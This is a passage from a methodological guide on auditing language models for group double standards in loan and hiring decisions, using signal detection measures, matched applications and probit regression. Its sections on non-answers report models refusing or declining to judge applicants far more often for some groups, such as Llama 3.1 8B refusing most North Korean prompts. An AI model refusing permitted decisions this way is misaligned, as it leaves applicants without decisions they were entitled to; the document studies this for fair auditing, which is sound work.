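Experts can fill some of these gaps. Morla and colleagues asked one practitioner in each field to review the cases, and did not mention fairness or demographics to them. The reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 labels, disagreed with five and were unsure about three. The hiring reviewer could not label three job candidates without knowing how senior the position was, and the underwriter would not decide a small-business loan without figures for cash flow and existing debts. Because each field had only one reviewer, it is unknown whether a second would have agreed.

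Experts have their own thresholds, like the social media labelers in *Fairness On The Ground*. A strict expert will label fewer applicants as qualified, which makes the model look more lenient by comparison. An expert who can see names may hold one group to a higher standard. Auditors should therefore remove names and other signs of group membership from the applications, then have several experts rate them.

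Even unbiased labeling mistakes distort the measured d' and c. Suppose a model has a d' of 2 and a c of 0.5, but 10 percent of the labels in each category are wrong, and the mislabeled cases are otherwise typical of their true category. The model's measured hit rate falls from 69 to 63 percent, and its false-alarm rate rises from 7 to 13 percent. The calculated d' is then about 1.46 and c about 0.40. If the labels are less accurate for one group than for the other, the audit will show a sensitivity gap that the model does not have.

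Lenders see repayment only for the loans they approved, which limits the use of later outcomes like this one, even though they seem more objective. Rejected applicants have no outcome, and they include the people an auditor would most want to know about if the lender was too strict. If the lender held group B to a higher bar, group B's approved applications will also be stronger than group A's, and few of them will be near the bar set for group A.

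Differences in repayment rates can look like evidence of a double standard where none exists. In the earlier example from *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, and 71 percent of blue borrowers and 64 percent of red borrowers repay. The rates differ because the blue borrowers who qualify are more likely to repay on average, but someone comparing only the rates would conclude that the bank had been stricter with the blue group.

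Invented applicants have no outcomes, so "qualified" in a test that uses them can mean only that the file meets the standard, not that the person would have repaid the loan or done the job well. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, a 2022 survey, similarly notes that in studies with fictitious résumés, the researcher observes an applicant's signal but never the true underlying type.

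Past human decisions are the easiest labels to get but the riskiest to use. Suppose a committee scored 100 applicants from each group, and in each group 40 scored above 60, including 30 who scored above 70. The committee approved group A applicants above 60 but required group B applicants to score above 70. If the auditor treats the committee's decisions as correct, a model that copies them makes no errors, and the auditor misses the double standard. A model that approves everyone above 60 also makes no errors for group A, but it approves 10 of the 70 group B applicants the committee rejected. These 10 count as false alarms, so the fair model appears to favor group B.

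If the labels come from a biased committee, the auditor can correct much of the resulting error by showing the model each file twice, once under a name from each group. The auditor must first remove any other clues to the original applicant's group. Both copies have the same label, however the auditor arrived at it. A model that ignores names will treat the copies alike and show no criterion shift, while a model with the committee's double standard will sometimes approve one copy and deny the other. The estimates of general strictness and d' will still be unreliable, because they measure how far the model agrees with a biased committee.

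### Pairs with a known better candidate

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids human ratings and past hires for the same reason. It starts from 186 real job advertisements in 25 categories and uses a language model to separate required qualifications from preferred ones. The model then writes a basic résumé that meets every requirement and none of the preferences. Weaker and stronger candidates are made from this résumé by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones, one, two or three at a time.

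Their rule ranks one candidate above another if the first has all of the second's relevant qualifications and at least one more. This avoids having to decide how many years of experience are worth a degree. But the rule cannot rank two candidates who each have a qualification the other lacks, which real recruiters often have to do.

Castleman and colleagues used two language models to write the résumés, in case a model favored its own style. They checked 80 pairs by hand, removed four with minor errors, and filtered out pairs whose texts differed by fewer than 120 characters. These corrections changed no model's result by more than 0.03. They also tried three versions of the prompts and report an average standard deviation of about 4 percent across them.

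They then asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 to choose the better candidate. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87 to 93 percent of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-5 in 83 to 90 percent. When they differed by three, both models chose correctly in 98 or 99 percent. Llama 3.3 70B was correct in 44 to 50 percent of pairs with a difference of one, mostly because it declined to choose. Scores were on average 0.09 lower on real résumés from an online forum than on the synthetic ones, so a test with invented applicants may make a model look better than it is.

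In another test, the model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates. An unbiased model would pick each group about half the time. Several models picked white men least often and tended to favor women and Black candidates, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference. For a sales job that required German, the differences were smaller or reversed.

A forced choice cannot measure general strictness, because the model has to select one candidate from every pair. Performance on pairs also does not predict performance on single applications. When Axt and colleagues showed people two applicants side by side, one qualified and one not, sensitivity rose from 0.98 to between 1.25 and 1.30. When the two were equally qualified, it fell to about 0.7. The criterion shift in favor of attractive applicants was much the same throughout.

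An approval audit can give the model the same résumés one at a time. The basic version, which meets every requirement, represents a qualified applicant, and the version missing a requirement represents an unqualified one. Each version needs a copy for every group. This keeps the labels clear and leaves the approval threshold to the model.

### Difficulty and proportions

Two levels of merit are enough to calculate d' and c. More levels show where the model's threshold lies and whether a double standard is confined to weak or strong applicants, but the auditor still has to decide which levels count as qualified. Calculating d' separately for easy and hard comparisons is safer than pooling them, because two bell curves may fit the pooled data poorly.

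A double standard can be hard to detect when the test cases are obvious. In hiring, Anthropic's Claude Haiku approved 99.3 percent of the candidates that Morla and colleagues had designed as clear acceptances and 0.2 percent of the clear rejections, a d' of about 5.3. On a test with equal numbers of each, a criterion shift of 0.2 between groups would produce an approval gap of about a quarter of a percentage point. At the difficulty of the Judgment Bias Task, where d' is around 1, the gap from the same shift would be about 7 points.

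This is why borderline cases are the largest category in *AgentFairBench*. But Morla and colleagues define a borderline case as one where either decision is defensible, so approving it is neither a hit nor a false alarm. Their measures compare a model's decisions on the same case under different names, so they work without a correct answer. To calculate d' and c, an auditor needs cases that are close to the bar but clearly on one side of it, like the 13s and 14s or the résumés with one requirement missing.

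The approval bar also varies by model. Claude Haiku approved 94 percent of the borderline loans, while Llama 3.1 8B approved 56 percent of the same ones. It makes sense to run a small pilot first and adjust the applications until neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. The auditor should make these adjustments using results for all groups combined, to avoid choosing cases because they happen to show a disparity.

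The share of qualified applicants does not enter the formulas for d' and c, because the hit rate uses only qualified applicants and the false-alarm rate only unqualified ones, but it does affect how precisely they are estimated. In a test with 180 qualified applicants and 20 unqualified ones, a single decision about an unqualified applicant moves the false-alarm rate by five percentage points. Equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants are a sensible default, and the share should be the same in every group. Giving the model one application at a time prevents it from adjusting its standard to the quality of the batch.

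### Names and stated membership

Names are the traditional sign of group membership, but they also suggest other things about a person. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their test. They identified the intended race every time, but they also associated Black-sounding names with lower social status in 56 percent of ratings, compared with none for white-sounding names. They took Hispanic-sounding names to belong to people born abroad in 95 percent of ratings. A criterion shift between sets of names therefore reflects everything the names suggest. Using many names per group at least keeps one unusual name from determining the result.

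Stating membership outright is clearer, and for some groups there is no alternative. Few names reveal a person's sexual orientation, for example, and the experiments that Neumark and Rich reviewed signaled it through membership of a gay organization. Castleman and colleagues used awards from professional associations for particular groups. Because an award may also look like an achievement, every group needs an equivalent one. An explicit sign may also make it easier for a model to recognize an audit. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) concludes that findings about bias can depend on which sign is used. Where possible, an auditor should run the test with both kinds of sign and report the results separately.

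The rest of the application should not reveal the applicant's group. Morla and colleagues left out pronouns, ages, locations, and any school or employer that might hint at it. Their automatic check for these details was so broad that it flagged a parking structure described as "40-year-old". They also rewrote two titles that revealed how difficult the case was meant to be.

### Using a second standard of merit

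People may reasonably object that no definition of a qualified applicant is neutral. A lender might care most about savings, while a community group might argue that steady work is better evidence about someone who has never had the chance to save. The auditor does not have to settle this, because the model's decisions stay the same when the labels change. The auditor can relabel the files under the community group's standard and recalculate everything.

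Suppose a model decides 100 loan files, each under a group A name and a group B name:

| Savings | Work history | Files | Approved, group A names | Approved, group B names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 40 | 34 | 32 |
| Strong | Weak | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Weak | Strong | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Weak | Weak | 40 | 6 | 8 |

Both groups have an approval rate of 50 percent. If strong savings make an applicant qualified, the hit and false-alarm rates are 78 and 22 percent for group A and 80 and 20 percent for group B, so d' is slightly higher for group B (1.68) than for group A (1.54). If a strong work history makes an applicant qualified instead, group A's rates stay the same, but group B's become 68 and 32 percent and its d' drops to 0.94. The criterion is zero for both groups under either standard.

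The model gives work history little weight when the name belongs to group B. An audit that used only the savings standard would have missed this. It matters only if work history ought to count, but people who disagree about that can now see how the choice of standard changes the audit's result.

A criterion shift between groups will often survive relabeling better than a sensitivity gap does, because relabeling a file changes its category in both groups at once and leaves the approval gap on the test the same. Measured overall strictness may change considerably, since the same approvals look more lenient under a more demanding standard. The pairs that Castleman and colleagues built avoid disputes over how to weight qualifications, because their ranking holds under any weights as long as every listed qualification counts in the applicant's favor.

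Before the test begins, the auditor should plan for the second standard by including enough files on which the two standards disagree. If savings and work history always rise and fall together in the files, both standards will give the same labels and the second analysis will add nothing. If the prompt specifies which standard to apply, the auditor has to rerun the model on the files with the new instructions as well as relabel them.

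## Recording refusals and other non-answers

A language model asked to approve or deny an application may instead decline to judge the person, call the case too close to decide, or ask for two more pay slips. The formulas for d' and c use only approvals and denials, so the auditor has to choose how to count these other replies, and that choice can hide a criterion shift or make one appear where there is none.

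### What each reply costs the applicant

A denial ends the application but gives the applicant a clear answer. US mortgage lenders also record standard reasons for a denial, and Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note in *Hidden in the Reasons* that these reasons determine what the applicant must fix before reapplying.

When a model refuses to decide, the applicant gets neither a decision nor a reason, and what happens next depends on the software that handles the model's output. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe screening and application-processing systems that pass this output along without a person reading every case. If such a system checks for the word "approve" and treats any other output as a denial, a refusal becomes an unexplained denial. If it sends the file to staff for review, the refusal may only delay the decision.

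A request for more information means more time and paperwork for applicants, and some will give up. Such a request is reasonable when a document is missing, but hard to defend if the model sends it to one group more often than to another with identical files.

An abstention is a judgment that the evidence does not settle the matter. When two candidates are equally qualified, Castleman and colleagues count abstaining as the right answer, because any choice would rest on something irrelevant. When one candidate is better, they count it as an error, but a less harmful one than choosing the weaker candidate. They reason that the employer may have to pay for a manual review but no qualified person loses a job, which holds only if someone does the review.

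The answer format can remove all these distinctions. Agarwal and colleagues gave four small open models 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except for details of the neighborhood, and required one line with a decision and one with reasons. Their software could read all 267,936 replies, so they had no non-answers to code. But "incomplete application" and "unverifiable information" were available only as reasons for denial, so a model that might otherwise have asked for a document could not. This format suits an audit of a lender that uses the same one, but the auditor should allow free replies if the lender does.

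### One data set under three codings

Suppose a model reads 200 loan files, 100 qualified and 100 unqualified, each under a group A name and a group B name. It sometimes asks for more documents instead of deciding:

| Files | Approved | Non-answer | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group A names | 69 | 8 | 23 |
| Unqualified, group A names | 16 | 7 | 77 |
| Qualified, group B names | 50 | 27 | 23 |
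| Unqualified, group B names | 7 | 16 | 77 |

The model denies exactly half of the files in each group, but it asks for documents on 7.5 percent of group A's files and 21.5 percent of group B's. The auditor can count these requests as denials, drop them, or keep them as a third response. Keeping them gives two criteria for each group, one for approving and one for denying:

| Coding | c, group A | c, group B | Criterion shift | d', group A | d', group B | Approval ratio |
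|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as denials | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| Dropped | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 0.79 |
| Kept, threshold for approving | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| Kept, threshold for denying | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.48 | 1.48 | – |

Dropping the non-answers removes over a third of the criterion shift and raises the approval ratio to almost four-fifths. It also produces a sensitivity gap of 0.24 in group B's favor, although the model separates qualified from unqualified applicants equally well in both groups. Counting non-answers as denials gives the right shift for approvals but hides that the model never denied group B more often.

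If the model had asked for documents equally often in both groups, with the same split by merit, the criterion shift would have been zero under every coding. The choice of coding would still affect measured strictness, since group A's c is 0.25 under one coding and 0.14 under another.

The applicants' final outcomes depend on how the lender's staff handle the non-answers. If the staff review every one and always decide correctly, the lender will approve 93 of group A's files and 84 of group B's, a ratio of 0.90, though group B's applicants will still have waited more often. If nobody reviews the non-answers, the ratio stays at 0.67.

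### Why dropping non-answers biases the result

In this data set, most of the model's requests for documents occur on files close to the decision threshold. Dropping those files leaves the easier ones, so the model seems better at deciding files than it is. The effect is larger for group B because more of its difficult files drop out.

Non-answers can also depend on merit more directly. Suppose a model approves 69 of 100 qualified files and 16 of 100 unqualified files in each group. It denies all the others in group A, but in group B it gives a vague non-answer to 42 of the 84 unqualified files it would otherwise have denied, perhaps because its training has made it reluctant to turn that group down. Dropping the non-answers raises group B's false-alarm rate from 16 percent to 28 percent (16 out of 58) and lowers its c from 0.25 to 0.05. The model then appears more lenient toward group B,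 even though it approved the same files under both sets of names.

If refusal depends only on the group, dropping non-answers distorts c and d' less but leaves out the main finding. Suppose a safety filter refuses a fifth of group B's files regardless of content, and the model treats the rest just as it treats group A's. After rounding, it approves 55 qualified group B files, gives non-answers to 27 and denies 18. For unqualified files, the numbers are 13, 25 and 62. With the non-answers dropped, the criterion shift is −0.01 and the approval ratio is 1.00. These figures describe the model's decisions reasonably well, but they omit that 52 of group B's 200 files got no decision, compared with 15 of group A's. Counting the non-answers as denials gives an approval ratio of 0.80 and a criterion shift of 0.25, and lowers group B's d' to 1.25. The filter's effect then looks like a mixture of strictness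 and poor discrimination between qualified and unqualified files.

Forensic scientists have argued over the same choice, because an examiner who compares fingerprints or cartridge cases can answer "inconclusive". According to *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, researchers have calculated error rates with all inconclusive answers treated as correct, and again with all of them treated as errors. For a study of handwriting examiners, *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) counts them as neither correct nor wrong and reports several different rates. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* calls error rates alone unsuitable when examiners can reach more than two conclusions. An approval audit has the same problem if it reports only the hit rate and false-alarm rate.

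### A second threshold on the evidence scale

Signal detection theory can account for non-answers by adding a second threshold. The model approves when the evidence is above the upper threshold, denies when it is below the lower one, and gives a non-answer in between. *How to make better forensic decisions* describes forensic examiners' inconclusive answers this way and points out that examiners avoid the cases in which noise makes a correct answer least likely.

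The auditor can find both thresholds with the formula for c. Counting non-answers as denials gives the threshold for approving, which is the ordinary c. Counting them as approvals gives the threshold for denying:

threshold for denying = −½[z(share of qualified not denied) + z(share of unqualified not denied)]

In the document-request example, the threshold for denial is 0 for both groups, but the threshold for approval is 0.25 for group A and 0.74 for group B. The model therefore requires stronger evidence to approve someone from group B.

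Whether a model should have a middle band depends on the costs. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) use decision theory in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* to argue that an inconclusive answer can be a sound choice. In lending, suppose a wrong approval and a wrong denial each cost 10 units and a manual review costs 2. Review is then the cheapest option whenever the chance that the applicant is qualified is between 20 and 80 percent. That calculation doesn't depend on the applicant's name, so it can't explain a wider band for group B on identical files. There is also a case against a wide band. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* summarizes the view of Dror and Langenburg, who think examiners should not be able to answer "inconclusive" when they have enough information to decide, because it offers an easy way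 out.

The auditor can check the two-threshold model by calculating d' with both ways of counting. The two values should be about the same, because moving a threshold does not move the curves. In the document-request data, they are 1.476 and 1.478 for group B. If the two values in an audit differ by more than chance would explain, two thresholds on a pair of equal bell curves are the wrong description.

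The check can also pass when the description is wrong. For the safety filter, the two values are 1.25 and 1.22, which look close enough. The calculated thresholds for group B, −0.30 and 0.50, imply a wide range of borderline applicants, but the model never assessed the refused files on their merits.

Very easy files are a better test. If a group of files averages three standard deviations of evidence above the midpoint, the document-request model will give a non-answer to only about 1 percent of them under group B names, while the filter will still refuse 20 percent. An auditor should therefore include some obvious approvals and denials, even though such files help little in measuring the criterion shift. Non-answers that cluster around the bar fit a second threshold, while a refusal rate that is similar at every level of merit and rises when the group sign appears suggests a separate process.

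It is also worth running each file with no group sign and with an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. If any added personal detail produces refusals, the group is not the trigger. Where the trigger does seem to be the group, the auditor should report the refusal rate for each group first, and then d' and c for the files that the model decided. The approval rate combines the two stages:

approval rate = (1 − refusal rate) × approval rate among decided files

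Both processes may operate in the same model. The refusal rate on very easy files then gives a rough estimate of the filter's share, and the extra non-answers near the bar can be attributed to the second threshold.

When the answer format forces a choice between approving and denying, one threshold is probably enough. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* tested whether people limited to two answers were guessing whenever the evidence fell in a middle zone. A model with one threshold fitted better than the guessing model in 18 of the 19 sets of judgments that showed a significant decisional bias, and in all 19 when the guessing zone was symmetrical.

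### Refusals triggered by a group

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an audit can miss a disparity if it drops refusals. The study asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room. The other asked what action to take in areas such as housing assistance and assigning tasks at work, which is closer to an approval decision. Each set produced 360 replies.

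Gemma 3 and Mistral refused no prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones in the first set, and 58 of 60 and 33 of 60 in the second. If the second set had been loan applications and Llama had approved every one it answered, the ratio of the North Korean approval rate to the American one would be 0.07 with refusals counted as denials and 1.00 with refusals excluded.

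Putting the refusals back did not help the tools that Kashif and colleagues tested, which score each reply's text for bias. A polite refusal contains nothing offensive, so most of the tools rated it as unbiased. With one word list, including the refusals lowered the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores from 2.16 to 1.95 in the first set, which made the group that Llama refused more often look better treated. An audit of approvals avoids this problem because it counts decisions instead of rating wording, but it can still wrongly treat a refusal as harmless.

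All the refusals came from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that North Korea may trigger refusals because of sanctions rather than prejudice about nationality. Their result shows that the problem can happen, but not how common it is in current lending or hiring systems.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied many more groups but a very different task. They put 41 groups into 800 templates asking for harmful content, such as insults or stereotypes about the group, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the last under two safety settings. Among religious groups, every model refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the most refusals. The differences between groups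 were significant in every case except GPT-4o's replies by gender.

In that study a refusal protects the group, whereas refusing to judge a loan applicant harms the applicant. The refusal rates therefore don't measure how often a model would decline to judge a Muslim applicant. The finding that changing only a group's name can change whether a model responds is still relevant to applications. A safety filter that is too sensitive to mentions of some groups in ordinary applications would do the most harm to the people it was meant to protect.

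Many bias benchmarks reward refusals. In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to choose between people from different Indian castes, religions, regions and tribes, but gave the models no relevant information. Their "refusal rate" combines declining to answer, choosing both people and choosing neither, and they treat a higher rate as better. Rewarding refusals makes sense when there is no basis for a choice, but a loan file normally provides one.

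Their results also show that refusal can depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. When GPT-4o was asked which of two people from different castes was responsible for something good, such as winning a scholarship, it refused 42 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for something bad. A prompt that asks whether to reject an applicant might similarly produce more refusals than one that asks whether to approve, so the auditor should use the same wording as the deployed system.

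One way to avoid refusals is to change the task. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks that ask models to guess things about a person in a photograph, such as their occupation. Five models refused between 35 and 100 percent of these prompts. The researchers then told the models that the photograph showed the user and asked for something unrelated to it, such as a short story, an explanation of a technical term or the answer to an exam question, and refusals fell to zero. All 20 models they tested this way still responded differently by group, for example by giving characters jobs stereotypically associated with the user's sex.

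This is a good way to find associations that refusals would hide. It cannot replace an approval test, because deciding on an application means judging the person, and a model that refuses to judge people in the test may also refuse when a lender uses it.

### Abstention between equal candidates

When an AI model compares two candidates, abstention fits naturally in the middle of the evidence scale. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* describes people who cannot say which of two stimuli is stronger when the difference they perceive is close to zero. Applied to résumés, this means the AI abstains when the difference in merit falls between two thresholds, one on either side of zero.

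Castleman and colleagues' results broadly fit this. Across the nine models, abstentions made up a median of 93 percent of errors on résumé pairs where one candidate was better. Llama 3.3 70B often declined to choose when the candidates differed by one qualification but was right in 76–88 percent of pairs that differed by three, so it apparently abstained less as the difference grew. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, because it chose the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors.

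Dropping abstentions can be misleading when models choose between equally qualified candidates. For nurse practitioner jobs, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the Black candidate in 37 percent of pairs and the white candidate in 14 percent, and abstained in the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Black candidate in about 2 percent and the white candidate in about 1 percent. Among the pairs they decided, both models favored Black candidates by at least two to one, but Claude decided only about 3 percent of pairs.

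Mentioning a candidate's group does not always make models less likely to choose between candidates. Castleman and colleagues found that abstention was generally less common when awards and organizations stated the candidate's group than when only a name implied it. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models released in 2026 to rank four candidates at a time for jobs, loans and medical care, with ties allowed. The models tied every set in which the same profile appeared under names suggesting four different races, but they also tied every set in which only a hobby or neighborhood differed. They never tied sets of profiles that varied in quality. Without the hobby comparison, an auditor might have concluded that the models were avoiding a choice about race.

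In an approval test, the model judges each applicant alone, so the width of this zone cannot be converted into a criterion. The hobby comparison is still useful for approvals, as is reporting how many cases the model declined to decide.

### A reporting rule

For each group and merit level, the auditor should publish the number of approvals, denials, refusals, abstentions and requests for information before excluding anything. The main approval ratio should treat non-answers the way the deployed system does. If the system rejects those cases, they count as denials. If staff review them, the auditor should report the model's own approval rate and, where possible, the outcome after review.

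The auditor should then calculate the criterion shift twice, once with non-answers counted as denials in both groups and once with them counted as approvals in both. If the two results have the same direction, the direction of the double standard does not depend on which coding is used. If they differ in direction, or one is near zero, the auditor should report both without choosing between them. The auditor can also report results with non-answers dropped, along with the share of files excluded from each group. A difference in non-answer rates between the groups is itself a finding, even when the criterion shift is zero.

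The auditor should set the rules for sorting replies before the test, and someone who cannot see the applicant's group should check a sample by hand. Kashif and colleagues' first search pattern missed twenty of Llama's refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe, which made the second set's refusal ratio 1.15 instead of 1.76. Mixed replies are the hardest to classify. The two people who checked replies for Khorramrouz and Levy agreed on 97 percent of full refusals but only 49 percent of partial ones. For a reply like "approved, subject to proof of income", the auditor can ask what the lender would do on receiving it, and record the condition separately. If the software retries after a refusal, the auditor should keep both the first and last replies.

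For the document-request example, the published result would be approval rates of 42.5 percent for group A and 28.5 percent for group B, non-answer rates of 7.5 and 21.5 percent, and a denial rate of 50 percent for both. The criterion shift would be 0.49 if non-answers count as denials and zero if they count as approvals.

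## Estimating strictness, criterion shift and sensitivity from the decisions

After sorting the replies, the auditor needs only four counts for each group: qualified applicants approved and denied, and unqualified applicants approved and denied. This example has 800 decisions, with 200 qualified and 200 unqualified applicants in each group. The model approves 160 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants from group A, and 148 qualified and 40 unqualified applicants from group B.

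Group A's hit rate is 0.80 and its false-alarm rate is 0.25. Their z-transforms are 0.842 and −0.674, so d' is 1.52 and c is −0.08. Group B's rates are 0.74 and 0.20, with z-transforms of 0.643 and −0.842, so d' is 1.48 and c is 0.10. The criterion shift is therefore 0.18, while the sensitivity gap and general strictness are both close to zero.

These are estimates, and another 800 applications would give different ones. The uncertainty in a z-transformed rate depends on the rate p and on the number of applications n behind it:

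variance of z(p) ≈ p(1 − p) ÷ [n × φ(z(p))²]

As before, φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The variance of group A's z-transformed hit rate is 0.16 ÷ (200 × 0.280²), or 0.0102. The other three variances are 0.0093, 0.0091 and 0.0102. If the two groups' applications are independent samples, the variances add up to 0.0388. The criterion shift is half of a sum of z-transforms, so its standard error is half the square root of 0.0388, or 0.099. The sensitivity gap is not halved, so its standard error is twice as large.

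| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General strictness | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.10 |
| Criterion shift (B minus A) | 0.18 | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.38 |
| Sensitivity gap (B minus A) | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.42 to 0.36 |

So 800 decisions are too few to tell whether a shift of this size is real. The data are compatible with no double standard and with one twice as large as the estimate. If the true shift were 0.18, a test like this would reach significance at the 5 percent level a little less than half the time. The near-zero estimate of the sensitivity gap is even less informative, because its interval includes gaps of up to about 0.35 in either direction.

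Comparing raw approval rates gives weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than the criterion shift does. The model approves 52.5 percent of group A and 47.0 percent of group B, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors, while the criterion shift is about 1.9 standard errors from zero. Estimating the shift involves separating the applicants by merit, which removes some of the noise.

### What matched applications add

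Now suppose the same counts come from 400 files, each decided once under a group A name and once under a group B name. The auditor can then see what happened to each file:

| Files | Approved under both names | Only under the group A name | Only under the group B name | Under neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 qualified | 142 | 18 | 6 | 34 |
| 200 unqualified | 34 | 16 | 6 | 144 |

A matched test reduces the uncertainty without changing the estimates. Some files are easy to approve under any name, and both groups get the same easy files, so chance differences in the choice of files mostly cancel out. To account for this, the auditor subtracts twice the covariance between the two groups' z-transformed rates when calculating the variance. The standard error of the shift falls from 0.099 to 0.056, and the 95 percent interval becomes 0.07 to 0.29, which excludes zero.

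A simpler check uses only the 46 files on which the decision changed. If names made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. Of these changes, 34 favored the group A name and 12 favored the group B name. The exact McNemar test, which compares this split with fair coin tosses, gives a p-value of about 0.002. The auditor should also look at qualified and unqualified files separately, because a sensitivity gap pushes the changes in opposite directions for the two kinds of file, and they can cancel out in the total.

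The benefit of matching depends on how consistently the model treats a file. If its decisions under the two names were related only through merit, the decision would change on about 141 files instead of 46, and matching would not reduce the standard error.

### The same model as a probit regression

The formulas handle two groups and two levels of merit. Regression is easier for anything more complicated. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) shows that the basic signal detection model is a probit regression. For one observer, with noise coded as −½ and signal as +½, the intercept is −c and the slope is d'.

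An audit adds a term for group and one for its interaction with merit:

z(probability of approval) = b₀ + b₁ × merit + b₂ × group + b₃ × merit × group

Merit is +½ for a qualified applicant and −½ for an unqualified one. Group is +½ for group B and −½ for group A. With this coding, each coefficient has a direct meaning:

| Coefficient | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b₀, intercept | −0.01 | General strictness with the sign reversed |
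| b₁, merit | 1.50 | Average d' of the two groups |
| b₂, group | −0.18 | Criterion shift with the sign reversed |
| b₃, merit × group | −0.03 | Sensitivity gap |

Two signs are reversed because the regression predicts approval, while a positive criterion means strictness. The regression also gives standard errors, which match those calculated by hand when the samples are independent.

Many programs code categories as 0 and 1 by default. *Choosing family and prior in brms*, a thread on a statistics forum, recommends the same kind of regression with the true state coded this way, and describes the effect of each added predictor as bias. With this coding, the group coefficient b₂ compares the groups only among unqualified applicants, whose merit is 0. For the earlier poor-reading model, b₂ would be +0.5, which looks like leniency toward group B even though the model's criterion shift is zero.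 Coding merit as ±½ avoids this problem.

An ordinary probit regression also treats all 800 decisions as independent. With matched applications, the auditor has to tell the software which decisions belong to the same file, either by clustering the standard errors or by adding an effect for each file. Otherwise the standard error stays at 0.099 and the auditor loses the benefit of matching.

### Graded merit

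Merit does not have to be all or nothing. In their tests of tool use, Dong and colleagues gave every question an evidence score. Sensitivity then becomes the slope of the model's "yes" rate against that score, and the criterion becomes the score at which the rate crosses one half. For approvals, the equation is:

z(probability of approval) = slope × (merit − crossing point)

The crossing point is easier than c to explain to a lender, because it is in units of merit. Suppose the files in the worked example were scored like the honor-society applications, with 13 points for the unqualified and 14 for the qualified. The model's approval rate would cross 50 percent at 13.44 points for group A and 13.57 for group B, so a group B applicant would need about an eighth of a point more for an even chance of approval.

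With only two levels of merit, this is another way of writing d' and c. With four or five, the auditor can also check the model's shape by seeing whether the z-transformed approval rates rise in a straight line as merit increases. A bend suggests that the bell curves fit badly or that the scores are unevenly spaced.

Two groups can have equal criteria but different crossing points. The poor-reading model has a c of 0.50 for both groups, but its slope is 2 for group A and 1 for group B. If the distance between qualified and unqualified applicants is 1, its crossing points are therefore 0.25 above the midpoint for group A and 0.50 above it for group B. Multiplying the difference by group A's slope gives 0.50, the same penalty that Neumark's correction gives for this model. The regression with graded merit therefore gives the same correction and depends on the same assumption, that merit raises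 the underlying score equally in both groups.

### Effects for profiles and names

Profiles at the same level of merit still differ, and so do names within a group. A multilevel regression allows for both by giving each profile and each name its own adjustment, drawn from a bell curve whose width the software estimates. *The bhsdtr package* (Paulewicz and Blaut) describes software that fits signal detection models with any number of grouping factors, nested or crossed. In a matched audit, profiles are crossed with groups because every profile appears in both groups, while each name is nested in one group.

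The name adjustments can change the conclusion. If names within a group shift the criterion with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the audit uses five names per group, names alone add a standard error of 0.15 × √(2/5), or 0.095, to the criterion shift. Combined with the 0.056 from the matched files, the total standard error is 0.11, and the shift of 0.18 is no longer significant. More files would not help, but 30 names per group would reduce the total to 0.07. Morla and colleagues, whose test also has five names per group, acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of a name from the effect of a group. They did check that no single name was responsible for their results by leaving out one name at a time, which moved the average spread in hiring scores by at most 3.3 points out of 100.

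Multilevel coefficients are also on a different scale, because they measure d' and the criterion shift against only the variation that remains after the profile adjustments. This makes both look larger. If profiles vary as much as that remaining noise, a d' of 1.50 becomes 2.12 and a shift of 0.18 becomes 0.26. To compare the coefficients with hand-calculated values, the auditor divides them by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the profile adjustments (here 1).

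### Rates of 0 or 1

If a model approves all 200 of group A's qualified applicants, the hit rate is 1 and its z-transform is infinite. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d' cannot be determined when one rate is 0 or 1 and the other is not. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each of the four counts. The hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5) ÷ (qualified applicants + 1), and the false-alarm rate is corrected the same way. The main alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of applicants behind the rate.

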